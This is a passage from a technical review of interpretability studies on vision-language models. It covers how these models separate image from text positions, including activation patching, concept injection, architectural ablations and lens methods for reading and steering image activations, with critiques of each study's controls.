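Activation patching supports the narrow gate hypothesis. The researchers copied the end-of-image activation from a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another. The model then had to complete "This animal is a". At the layers where the edit worked best, the copied animal became a more likely completion than the original in about 90 per cent of cases for Chameleon and 75 per cent for Emu3. The same edit had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

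Text positions in a native model can therefore attend to one marker instead of locating hundreds of image positions. The marker has the same embedding in every prompt and has already collected the image's content. It must still draw that content from the image positions, so using a marker only partly removes the need to tell image from text.

Further training can largely remove the narrow gate, so the models' design doesn't require it. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 more examples while preventing text from attending to the end-of-image token. Afterwards, the models performed almost as well with the token blocked as with it available. Models trained on the same data without the block still depended on the token.

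The researchers suggest three causes for the narrow gate: learning to generate images as well as text, training from scratch, and using image codes that represent local visual detail rather than meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no narrow gate, so generation can't be the only cause. Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch and both use such image codes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two factors.

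### Putting text vectors at image positions

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced image vectors with text vectors to see whether the model would attend to them differently. They mainly used PaliGemma-3B, a spliced model with 18 layers and 1,024 image positions. They chose eight meaningful words from each image's caption. For each word, they found the image vector with the highest cosine similarity to the word's vector and overwrote it with the word's vector before the first layer.

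Attention to the edited positions rose in early, middle and late layers. The same happened in Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B, while attention to the other image positions changed much less. The edit kept each position's place in the sequence, so the attention heads must have responded to the new vectors.

Shanbhag and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic density. Image vectors have already passed through a vision encoder, so they start with more meaning than word embeddings do. On this view, the language model attends more to the inserted words because they still need further processing.

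This explanation is wrong about what attention does. More attention to an inserted word means that other positions draw on it more, not that the model processes it more.

A simpler explanation is that each inserted word comes from the caption and so appears twice in the prompt, and language models often have attention heads that respond to repeated tokens. The edit may also change the meaning at the position, although Shanbhag and colleagues assume that it doesn't. Image and text vectors are nearly at right angles on average, so even the most similar image vector could be a poor match.

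The inserted word vectors may also differ in length from the image vectors they replace, which affects how much each layer changes their direction. The researchers describe no control for this. A better experiment would scale each word vector to the length of the image vector it replaces. It would also test words that don't appear in the caption, and image vectors from other pictures.

The evidence for semantic density is also weak. The nearest neighbours of a word such as "car" in the embedding table were mostly spelling variants, while the nearest neighbours of a patch showing a blueberry were other patches of fruit. But the researchers used a few hand-picked examples, and they compared words with the whole vocabulary but patches with other patches from the same picture. Patches of the same fruit may be neighbours simply because they look alike.

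Another of their experiments copied activations from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15–17, at either the image positions or the text positions. They measured the change in the model's prediction for the next word with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of word $x$ before the edit and $q(x)$ is its probability after it. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. It averaged 0.20 for edits at image positions and 34.23 for edits at text positions. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image activations hardly change from layer to layer, while text needs processing throughout the model.

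The two edits are not comparable, however. The text edit includes the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. After layer 17, the last layer, the activation at that position goes straight to the output layer, so replacing it with an early activation would wreck the prediction even if the model processed image and text in the same way. An edit at an image position can change the prediction only if a later layer attends to that position, so an image edit after layer 17 has no effect. A fairer test would edit only the text positions before the last one.

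In PaliGemma2-10B, the effect also depends on which layers the activations are copied from. Copying text activations from layers 2–6 into the last four of the model's 42 layers lowered the score of the correct answer by 16.70, but copying them from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. The model had apparently finished most of the necessary processing at text positions about halfway through its layers, which contradicts the claim that those positions need its full depth.

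In Qwen2-VL, the text comes after the image, so the causal mask prevents image positions from attending to the text. The researchers also report this lack of attention, but they treat it as a sign of one-way integration.

Finally, they turned off the 20 attention heads in PaliGemma-3B that attended most to the image. The share of captions that a judge model rated as accurate fell from 83 to 66 per cent, while accuracy on questions stayed at 68 per cent. Those heads therefore seem to matter for describing an image, but this test gives no sign that the model needs them to answer questions.

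### Adding a concept that isn't in the image

Models can also mistake the source of content that a researcher adds directly to their activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models in *Did I See It or Think It?* They call the task reality monitoring, a psychological term for telling perceived content from internally generated content.

To get a vector for a concept such as "dog", they recorded the last activation from the prompt "Tell me about dog", subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words and scaled the result to length 1. They then added this vector, $\hat v$, to an activation:

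$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\|h\|\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the added vector is 20 per cent as long as the activation. In the main experiment, the researchers used a plain grey image and added the vector while the model generated its answer. In the prompt, they told the model that an experimenter might inject a "thought" separate from the image. They asked it what the main object in the image was, whether there was an injected thought, and what that thought was.

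A response counted as correct if it reported an injection, named the concept and did not also name it as the object in the image. Gemma-3-27B met all three conditions for 34.7 per cent of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in three of 972 trials that had none, and never reported one in response to random vectors.

The added vector can also make the model say a word without detecting anything unusual. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this by adding the same vectors while asking for the first word that came to mind. They summarise the result as 35 per cent against 3 per cent, but those figures use different scoring rules. Like-for-like comparisons give:

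| How answers were scored | Asked about injected thoughts | Asked for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact word | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Language model as judge | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| Similarity of word embeddings | 34.7% | 15.3% |

The embedding rule is lenient and accepts, for example, "loyalty" for "dog". Asking about injected thoughts helps under all three rules, by 19 to 28 percentage points depending on the rule.

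No other model showed this benefit. The next table gives exact-word scores, plus the share of trials in which the model reported the added concept as the object in the grey image, scored by embedding similarity:

| Model | Correct response about the injected thought | Named as the first word | Reported as the object in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
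| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.3% | Did not follow the format | 48.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection for 61 per cent of concepts but rarely named the right concept, so detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities.

Gemma-3-27B often misidentifies the source too. Doubling the vector's strength raised the share of concepts the model reported as visible from 23 to 51 per cent. Removing the sentence stating that a thought is separate from the image raised that share to 65 per cent. When the prompt asked about the injection before the image, the share of correct responses fell to zero.

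Adding a second vector, trained to favour reporting an injection, brought correct responses under that reordered prompt back to 38.7 per cent, so the information had still been available to the model. With a different introduction, the same vector made the model report more injections, but the model still described the concept as part of the image.

If the model reports a concept as visible, that doesn't prove it treats the concept as visual input. The vector is present while the model writes its whole answer, so it may simply make the concept's name more likely wherever the model has to name something.

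Adding vectors only at the image positions avoids this problem, because the added vectors can then affect the answer only through attention. These tests used visual concept vectors built from the average activation at the image positions. When the vectors were added at layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, the model reported the concept as visible in almost half of the trials and almost never reported an injection. Random vectors at the same positions led it to report an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials. Unusual activations at image positions can therefore lead the model to report an injection, but it usually treats meaningful visual content as part of the picture.

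Concept vectors built from text did not work at image positions, as Rajaram and colleagues also found in LLaVA-NeXT. This makes it hard to say how much the position itself matters, because the successful experiments at image and answer positions used different vectors and layers. A direct test would add the same vector at the same layer to both kinds of position.

A visible object also interferes with the added concept. When the image contained an unrelated object, Gemma-3-27B's share of correct responses fell from 34.7 to 2.7 per cent. To find out at which layers this happens, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations at the image positions with those from a grey image, from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at layer 5 or 15 brought the share back to about 33 per cent, but starting at layer 25 or later did not help.

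The interfering information therefore reaches the text positions between about layers 15 and 25 of 62. This roughly agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that their vectors stopped working by the middle layers of the smaller Gemma-3-12B.

The same edits also affect ordinary descriptions, when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs and added a visual vector for an object that wasn't there. The object appeared in 87 per cent of the captions, compared with none before the edit. When they asked whether the object was in the image, "yes" answers rose only from 7 per cent to between 12 and 19 per cent, and unrelated or random vectors had a similar effect. Yes-or-no questions would therefore have missed most of the false content.

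## What happens when models are built or trained differently

Editing a finished model shows which signals it depends on, but a model trained without those signals might learn another way to do the same job. To test this, researchers have to train models that differ in only one signal. Most such comparisons measure benchmark scores, and very few measure whether a model confuses image and text.

### Position indices

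*Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* shows how far dependence and need can differ. It examines the height and width indices that Qwen3-VL gives to image patches. These indices affect attention between text and image, and also attention among patches of the same image. The researchers wanted to remove one effect and keep the other, which no single set of indices can do. Let $R_{xa}$ be the rotation between text token $x$ and patch $a$. Then the rotation between two patches is

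$$R_{ab}=R_{xa}^{-1}R_{xb}$$

If a text token has the same rotation to two patches, those rotations cancel and leave no rotation between the patches, so the model would lose the layout of the image. The researchers therefore gave each patch two sets of indices and used one for each kind of attention. The neutral set gives every patch in an image the indices that a text token would have at the image's time index.

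Using neutral indices between text and image removes the height and width differences that could mark a patch as visual. When text attends to a patch, position therefore has the same effect as it would for a word in that slot.

The researchers trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on the Qwen3-VL design. At each size, the four versions had the same starting weights, data and settings, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. They also switched the indices in the released Qwen3-VL models without retraining them. The table shows how often each 2-billion-parameter model correctly located an object from a description. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area.

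| Height and width indices | Released model, indices switched | Model trained this way |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Neutral between text and image | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Neutral among patches | 18.5% | 82.2% |
| Neutral in both | 18.7% | 82.8% |

The released model's performance collapses without the indices among patches, but a model trained without them does almost as well as one trained with them. This is probably because vision encoders record patch positions themselves, so the image vectors already carry enough of the layout. The indices still help with precision. When the overlap had to reach 90 per cent, training with neutral indices among patches lowered the score by 0.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 4.1 points at 4 billion.

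Neutral indices between text and image raised the average score on spatial reasoning by 1.2 and 1.3 points at the two sizes, and the strict location score by 1.2 points at both. With two other position schemes, the strict score rose by between 1.4 and 9.1 points, though those results come from a single seed. *MODIX* (2026) reports that V2PE's smaller index steps at image positions changed InternVL3.5-8B's scores on ScienceQA and ChartQA by less than half a point.

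Models can therefore work without one of the cues that might distinguish image positions from text positions. But none of these benchmarks pairs an image with a conflicting caption, so the results don't show whether models without the cue confuse image content with text content more often.

### Separate weights

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested whether image positions benefit from weights of their own. They trained every part of their models from scratch on the same data sources and matched the total computation, including any spent on training a vision encoder beforehand. One design adds a second feed-forward network to some layers, for image positions only:

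$$h_i'=h_i+F(N(h_i))+m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i))$$

Here $F$ is the network that all positions share, $N$ is a normalisation step and $\Delta F$ is the extra network. The software sets $m_i$ to 1 at image positions and 0 at text positions. Image positions use both the shared network and the extra one, whereas in CogVLM they use only their own.

The models in the table share a 1.7-billion-parameter design, and all except the first have 0.4 billion extra parameters. The scores are averages over 16 image benchmarks, over the subset of those about charts and writing in images, and over 12 text benchmarks.

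| Extra parameters | Used by | Image questions | Charts and writing | Text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Vision encoder before the language model | Image | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| Extra networks in layers 1–8 | Image | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Extra networks in layers 1–8 | Image and text | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
| Wider shared networks in layers 1–8 | Image and text | 40.1 | 29.6 | 51.2 |
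| Narrow extra networks in every layer | Image | 39.4 | 31.3 | 50.7 |
| Extra networks in layers 21–28 | Image | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |

Reserving the early networks for image positions was worth 2.7 points on image questions, compared with opening the same networks to all positions.

The gain from the early networks more likely comes from the additional processing than from labelling image positions. The extra networks could label these positions because they add something to the residual stream only there. But networks in every layer could supply the same label from the first layer onwards, and they raised the score by only 0.4 points. A comparison of activations between layers also supports the processing explanation, since models with the early networks change their image vectors mostly in the first eight layers, while the model with no extra parameters keeps changing them in shared layers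 4 to 13.

Brown and colleagues also took a language model trained only on text and continued its training with images. One version gave image positions their own copy of the weights in every layer, much as CogVLM does, and another did so in only the first eight layers. The first version scored lower on image questions, despite having 3.5 times as many image-only parameters.

### Masks and modality embeddings

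Neither study provides a controlled test of how the attention mask or modality embeddings like ViLT's would affect role separation in a current model. Brown and colleagues let patches attend to one another in both directions in all their models, the position study changed only the indices, and neither study included modality embeddings.

One experiment could test the effects of both the attention mask and an explicit image label. Researchers would train four versions of a spliced model from the same starting weights, with the same data and seeds. Two would use causal attention within the image, and two would use two-way attention. In each pair, one version would add a learned vector to every image position, and the other would add a learned vector to every image and text position. Both versions would have the same number of parameters, but only the first would have a label that distinguishes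 image positions from text.

For a fair comparison, the researchers should remove the projector's bias from all four models, because it can already act as a modality embedding. They should also scale image vectors to the length of text vectors, because a short modality embedding would barely change the direction of a long image vector.

Researchers could then test each model on the conflicting images and captions that Hua and colleagues used, with normal, missing and swapped labels. A modality embedding might help little with questions about the caption, because it would mark both the caption and the question as text. Finally, they could remove the embedding from the trained model to see whether the model depends on it.

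### Images supplied layer by layer

Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied a larger change by comparing a spliced model with the two designs that keep the image out of the sequence, which are gated cross-attention and the variant that uses only the existing attention layers.

All three designs used the same vision encoder, number of image vectors, training data and training settings. Their projectors also had the same structure, but the two layer-by-layer designs need a separate one for each layer that receives image features. The researchers trained the designs with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the designs were trained for the same number of passes through the data, but the spliced models used more computation because image positions go through every part of every layer.

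The spliced models scored best overall. The attention-only design came close, and gated cross-attention was far behind. The spliced models' lead over the other two was widest for reading text in images and for video.

The researchers plotted image and text activations from each layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models along the first three principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In the spliced model, image and text formed separate clouds in the middle layers and merged by the last layers. In the other two designs, the clouds stayed apart at every layer.

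These plots are better evidence of separation than of merging. Any gap between clouds in three dimensions also exists in the full space, but clouds that overlap in the plot may be far apart along a dimension it doesn't show. The researchers give no distances. In LLaVA-1.5, Kachko and colleagues found that most clusters still contained a single modality even at layer 29. The image vectors in a spliced model may well move towards the text region yet remain distinguishable from text.

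The separation lasts in the other designs because each projector makes its own version of the encoder's features, and nothing carries over from the version in the layer before. The researchers confirmed this with centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among positions in two layers. The pattern among image positions changed gradually in the spliced model, with the largest changes in late layers, but changed abruptly from layer to layer in the other two.

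Suharitdamrong and colleagues think the spliced models score best because their image positions can attend to one another, which builds up fine visual detail. They tested this by filtering out the finest variation across the image grid, in one quarter of the layers at a time. The spliced models' scores fell the most, mainly on charts and text in images. Separation alone doesn't explain the original scores, since gated cross-attention keeps the image strictly apart and scored worst. Nor does the amount of attention to the image, which was almost the same in the spliced and attention-only models.

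That test doesn't treat the three designs quite equally. In a spliced model, detail that the filter removes in one layer is missing from the residual stream in later layers. In the other designs, the next unfiltered layer receives a fresh copy of the features. The spliced models could therefore lose more even if all three designs used fine detail equally.

### Training on images changes how a model handles text

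Training on images can also change how a model links items in a text-only prompt. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer on a puzzle. The prompt lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then gives each shape an item, such as "circle: a, triangle: b". The model has to work out which item goes with red. The training prompts contained at most eight objects. On longer text-only prompts, the model averaged 37.2 per cent accuracy after training only on text. It averaged 69.5 per cent after further training in which images replaced the list of coloured shapes, followed by more text training.

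The proposed explanation for the gain is a shift from positional to symbolic binding. With positional binding, the model separately identifies "red" and "circle" as belonging to the first pair in the list, then returns the item whose shape has the matching place. This fails on long prompts because the model has never learned to use a ninth or tenth place. With symbolic binding, the position for "circle" receives information about "red" from its neighbour, and the model uses the colour itself to find the right item, which works for prompts of any length.

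The experiment distinguished positional from symbolic binding by patching activations between pairs of prompts for which the two strategies would give different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on positional binding in its last layer, while the image-trained model relied mostly on symbolic binding.

They hypothesize that images make positional binding useless because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. But their formal description of the task gives each object its own image, so a model could still count images. Another possible reason is that a patch vector can hold an object's colour and shape together, so the model already has a link between the two.

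Before it saw any images, the second model had also practised on text with meaningless tokens between the pairs and on a simpler task of matching colours to shapes, so images were not the only difference in training. The meaningless tokens alone raised accuracy from 37.2 to 57.5 per cent. The remaining 12-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, if the runs are treated as independent. A better control would go through every stage of training with text in place of the images.

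Buzeta and colleagues found a similar shift in released Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the strength of symbolic binding by that of positional binding, and tested accuracy on a two-step text puzzle about people, foods and cities:

| Generation | Binding ratio, text model | Binding ratio, vision-language model | Accuracy, text model | Accuracy, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
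| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

The ratio rises in every generation, but the size of the rise doesn't closely match the change in accuracy. Qwen2's ratio rises more than Qwen2.5's, yet its accuracy hardly changes. The released models in each pair may also differ in their text training.

A model that binds by content could use the image's vectors to locate it anywhere in a prompt. That would fit Hua and colleagues' finding that models could still identify the image after the image and caption labels were swapped. But Buzeta and colleagues tested links between items, not between a source and its positions, so the connection is speculative.

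### Words that direct a model to the image or the text

In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can improve a model's choice of source. They added two words to the vocabulary, "look" for the image and "read" for the text, and trained only their embeddings. Each embedding is a single vector, so the two together have about 5,000 trainable numbers.

Suppose an image shows a purple frog, the caption calls it green, and the prompt asks for the color in the image. The model should say "purple". It passes the FLIP test if it answers correctly and then gives the new answer when the requested source changes, for example when the frog in the image becomes orange. It passes the STAY test if it answers correctly and keeps its answer when the other source, here the caption, changes.

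They trained the words on such pairs. Let $m(y\mid C)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ for the original prompt $C$, and let $C'$ be the prompt after the requested source changes the right answer from $v$ to $v'$. Besides the usual training on correct answers, they rewarded large values of

$$\Delta_{\text{old}}=m(v\mid C)-m(v\mid C'),\qquad \Delta_{\text{new}}=m(v'\mid C')-m(v'\mid C)$$

so that the change makes the old answer less likely and the new one more likely. The table gives averages over three models, Gemma-3-4B and two small Qwen3.5 models, on four benchmarks. LoRA, the last method, trains small additions to the language model's own weights, with over 20 million parameters.

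| Method | Image requested: accuracy | FLIP | STAY | Text requested: accuracy | FLIP | STAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 55.5% | 36.7% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Learned word | 80.0% | 66.4% | 73.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Learned vector at the start of the prompt | 74.2% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| LoRA | 91.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

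The model's weights didn't change, so the learned word could only draw on differences between image and text that the model already represented. The English instruction used those differences less. This is the clearest evidence from training that a model can separate its sources better than its ordinary behaviour suggests.

Some of the gain may come from training the words on the same kind of task as the test, which was not done for the English instruction. The models also chose from a short list of answers instead of writing their own. But the gain wasn't only from memorised answers, since the FLIP score for image requests was 65.7 per cent, almost the same as before, on colours, objects and other values left out of training.

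The models often gave the wrong meaning for the words. When Dassen and colleagues asked whether "look" refers to the image or the caption, Gemma-3-4B chose the caption. Overall, it identified the correct source 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B. The reported scores are all multiples of 12.5 per cent, so the test may have had as few as eight questions. The result is still plausible, because training rewarded the words' effect on answers and never the models' ability to define them. An embedding can steer a model towards the image without being similar to the embedding of the word "image".

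A model can also choose the right source but fail to find the relevant part of it. On frames from news videos, the learned word gave Qwen3.5-4B a FLIP score of only 20.2 per cent for image requests. Cropping each frame around the relevant region raised the score to 48.6 per cent without any retraining.

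## Reading content from image positions

When a model gives a wrong answer about an image, it may have failed to represent the relevant content, or it may have represented the content but not used it. To find out which, researchers try to read words from the activations at image positions. Most methods compare an activation with stored vectors that each stand for a word, and return the words whose vectors match best. This works only if the image position and the stored vectors share a format, so that the direction for "dog" is the same in both. In early layers, image positions often don't share the format of text vectors at the same layer, though researchers usually assume they do.

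### The logit lens on LLaVA

In 2024, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image positions of LLaVA-1.5. This method scores an activation against the output layer's vector for each word. The projector's output was unreadable, but the activations matched words increasingly well in later layers, even though training did not directly reward this.

Training pushes the last layer's activation at a text position towards the output vector of the next word. LLaVA's training doesn't do this at an image position, where the last layer's output can't affect the answer. The logit lens therefore tends to work best in the layers where image positions have the least influence left on the answer.

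A readable word may also be a prediction instead of a description. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a picture of written text. The logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word, at a patch showing the word "couch".

Adjusting the format separately at each layer didn't solve the problem. Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens, which trains a small linear correction for each layer so that the decoded words match the model's final output. Compared with the logit lens, it raised the share of readable image positions from 7.1 to 8.9 per cent in one model but lowered it in three others, in one case from 34.3 to 25.2 per cent. The reason may be the training target, because the final output at an image position need not describe the image.

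### Comparing patches with words in sentences

LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues propose, replaces the vocabulary with activations from real phrases:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of pictures through the language model, without any images.
2. Store the activations of the words at eight layers, along with the phrase each came from, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
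3. Take the activation at an image position and compute its cosine similarity with every stored activation, whatever layer it came from.
4. Return the closest matches, with their phrases and layers.

For a patch of a clock tower, one close match was the word "clocks" in "large stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. For nine of them, they trained only a projector between an existing vision encoder and an existing language model. The other six were released models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-5 saw each image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and judged whether any of the top five words related to it:

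| Method | Stored vectors | Image positions judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output vectors of the vocabulary | 24% |
| Embedding lens | Input embeddings of the vocabulary | 32% |
| LatentLens | Activations of words in phrases | 68% |

These figures are averages over models and layers. In the nine trained models, the logit lens scored below 25 per cent in early layers, but reached 60 to 80 per cent in late layers of the models built on OLMo, an open language model. LatentLens results also varied by model, averaging 55 to 62 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B but only 33 to 35 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

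The judge agreed with the researchers' own ratings in 84 per cent of 1,020 cases. But the criterion was lenient, because one related word out of five was enough to meet it, and the judge accepted loose associations and words for things elsewhere in the image.

Two of the paper's other experiments show how much a projector can score without describing patches well. A projector trained for 100 steps scored about 12 per cent. Another, trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, scored about 38 per cent, with generic words such as "background" and "upper". The 68 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 68 per cent of positions hold a specific description of their patch.

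The comparison also favours LatentLens because all its stored phrases describe pictures. The other two methods can return any vocabulary entry, including word fragments and punctuation. A fairer test would restrict all three methods to the same words and score each patch's words against an unrelated image.

### Image vectors resemble text from later layers

Because LatentLens searches several layers at once, it can test the assumption about format. Image vectors at the input mostly matched text activations from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16. In one model combining OLMo with a SigLIP vision encoder, most of the closest matches for these vectors came from layer 8. From about that layer onwards, image positions matched text from their own layer. Some other models matched a single text layer throughout.

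Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap. They attribute it to image vectors arriving with context from the vision encoder, while word embeddings gain context only over the first few layers. In the nine trained models, the similarity between text activations and their own input embeddings fell quickly, often below 0.4 by layer 4. For image activations, it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, which is consistent with long vectors changing direction slowly.

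In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image vectors entered the language model at a later layer. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the normal model, 53.3 with entry at layer 5, and 51.3 with entry at layer 10. Image vectors can apparently skip the first few layers with little loss in performance, which would make sense if they already resemble text vectors from deeper in the model.

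Even the closest match can have low similarity. At layer 16, several of the trained models had two groups of image positions, one with a top similarity of 0.15 to 0.2 and another with 0.35 to 0.4. Image positions can therefore be readable even when they are well separated from text. The matched words also depend partly on chance in training. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projector with a different random seed, on average only half of the top five matches stayed the same.

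### Positions with little content

Some image positions may contain no image content to read. Fan and colleagues grouped the vectors that enter LLaVA-1.5's language model by similarity and found that about 40 per cent hardly depend on the image.

Fan and colleagues divide these into sink tokens and dead tokens. One kind of sink token starts in CLIP, where it has an unusually long vector. They averaged these vectors within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a similarity above 0.99 across images. The language model makes little use of these tokens. A second kind of sink token attracts attention inside the language model, and after the second layer it becomes nearly identical to the token at the start of the prompt.

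Dead tokens are more common, at about 30 per cent of image positions. They also look alike across images but receive little attention. Their closest word embeddings are mostly punctuation and fragments of words. Fan and colleagues call the remaining 60 per cent alive.

To check whether the model needs these positions, they removed them before the first layer. The table gives the average over all benchmarks and the score for locating objects from descriptions:

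| Positions removed | Average score | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive or sink tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

The last row is a control. It shows that losing that many positions can lower benchmark scores, so insensitive benchmarks don't explain the lack of harm in the other rows. The experiment covers only LLaVA-1.5, and models with other vision encoders may have a different share of positions that can be lost without harm.

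Averaging over all image positions can therefore mislead. Suppose 40 per cent of positions hold the same vector $s$ in every image, and the rest have an average of $a$ in one image and $a'$ in another. The overall averages are $0.4s+0.6a$ and $0.4s+0.6a'$. If the two images have nothing in common, so that $s$, $a$ and $a'$ are all at right angles, and if $a$ and $a'$ have equal length, the similarity of the averages is

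$$\frac{0.16\|s\|^2}{0.16\|s\|^2+0.36\|a\|^2}$$

This value is 0.31 when $s$ and $a$ have the same length and 0.80 when $s$ is three times as long. A researcher could conclude that the model represents the two images similarly even though only the empty positions match.

Even positions with content seldom match an object's name exactly. Fan and colleagues checked whether an object's label was among the five word embeddings closest to each position inside its labelled outline. It was for about 2 per cent of positions at the input and about 10 per cent after the seventh layer. This test is much stricter than the one for LatentLens, because a colour, a part of the object or a related word does not count as a match.

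### When a word in the question reaches the image

Another response to the format problem is to measure how an activation affects the model's later output. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in text models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how small changes to an activation at layer $l$ change the final activations at the same and later positions. The lens averages this matrix over many inputs and then applies the output layer $W_U$, as the logit lens does:

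$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\bar{J}_l\,h_i^l$$

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the lens to one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The study is small, with 39 main images and 13 object categories. The model answered yes every time it was asked whether an image contained a lamp, in 39 trials with a lamp and 39 without.

The activations at the image positions did distinguish present from absent objects. The table shows the median rank of an object's name among the 32,000 words and word pieces in the vocabulary, with 1 as the best:

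| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the image | 16 | About 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The plain logit lens gave the same separation, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method.

The question came before the image in these prompts, so image positions could attend to the word "lamp". This probably explains why naming an absent object raised its median rank from 430 to 111. So a word read from an image position may come from the prompt, unless the question follows the image.

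The ranks don't fully support the post's suggestion that the model registers the object's absence. A rank of 111 is still in the top 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary, and a weaker signal for "lamp" isn't a representation that there is no lamp. But the model could use the difference. When asked to choose between an absent object and a present one, it was right in 75 of 78 cases, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog".

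The author also tested whether directions from the lens affect the model's descriptions by swapping the amounts of "dog" and "cat" in the activations. The model then described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength changed nothing. However, the animal changed fully only at 1.25 to 1.5 times the strength of an exact swap. The edit also covered the prompt, so the test doesn't isolate what the image positions contribute.

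### Reading with a direction and steering with it

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compares directions from word embeddings with directions from the model's response to a question, and shows that a direction can be good for reading a property but nearly useless for changing it.

They start with a question $q$, such as which word best describes the colour of an object, and average the image vectors in the object's region to get $\hat{v}$. They then compute how an activation near the end of the model, at the position that predicts the answer, changes when $\hat{v}$ changes slightly. Averaging over a few images gives a matrix $J_q$. The score for a word $t$ is

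$$z_t=w_t\cdot J_q(\hat{v}-\hat{v}_0)$$

where $w_t$ is the word's output vector and $\hat{v}_0$ is the average of $\hat{v}$ over the sample images. The Jacobian lens uses the same matrix for every prompt, whereas this method has one for each question.

The formula also shows how to change an answer. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $\hat{v}$ changes the gap between the scores of a target word and the original word by

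$$(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})\cdot J_q\,\delta=\left[J_q^{\top}(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})\right]\cdot\delta$$

For a $\delta$ of fixed length, the change is largest when $\delta$ points along the vector in brackets. The alternative is to subtract one word embedding from another, such as "yellow" from "pink". de Senneville and colleagues added each kind of direction at the object's positions in Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same length for both. The table compares how often each method read the right answer from four options with how often it changed the model's answer to the target:

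| Property | Reading, word embeddings | Reading, model's response | Steering, word embeddings | Steering, model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 51.7% | 72.5% | 6.8% | 83.5% |
| Material | 64.5% | 78.9% | 15.0% | 82.2% |
| Shape | 41.3% | 65.5% | 15.3% | 86.3% |
| Activity | 53.3% | 84.9% | 4.3% | 80.3% |
| Object name | 61.4% | 78.7% | 4.7% | 43.8% |

A direction can be used to read colour if it varies with colour from one image to the next, but it can only change the answer if later layers respond to it. Word embeddings rarely change the answer, so an image position doesn't seem to store yellow as the embedding for "yellow". Output vectors also come from text, but they work well once $J_q$ has translated them into the format of the image vectors. Four other models showed the same pattern for colour, with success rates of 3 to 5 per cent for word embeddings and 70 to 77 per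 cent for the translated directions.

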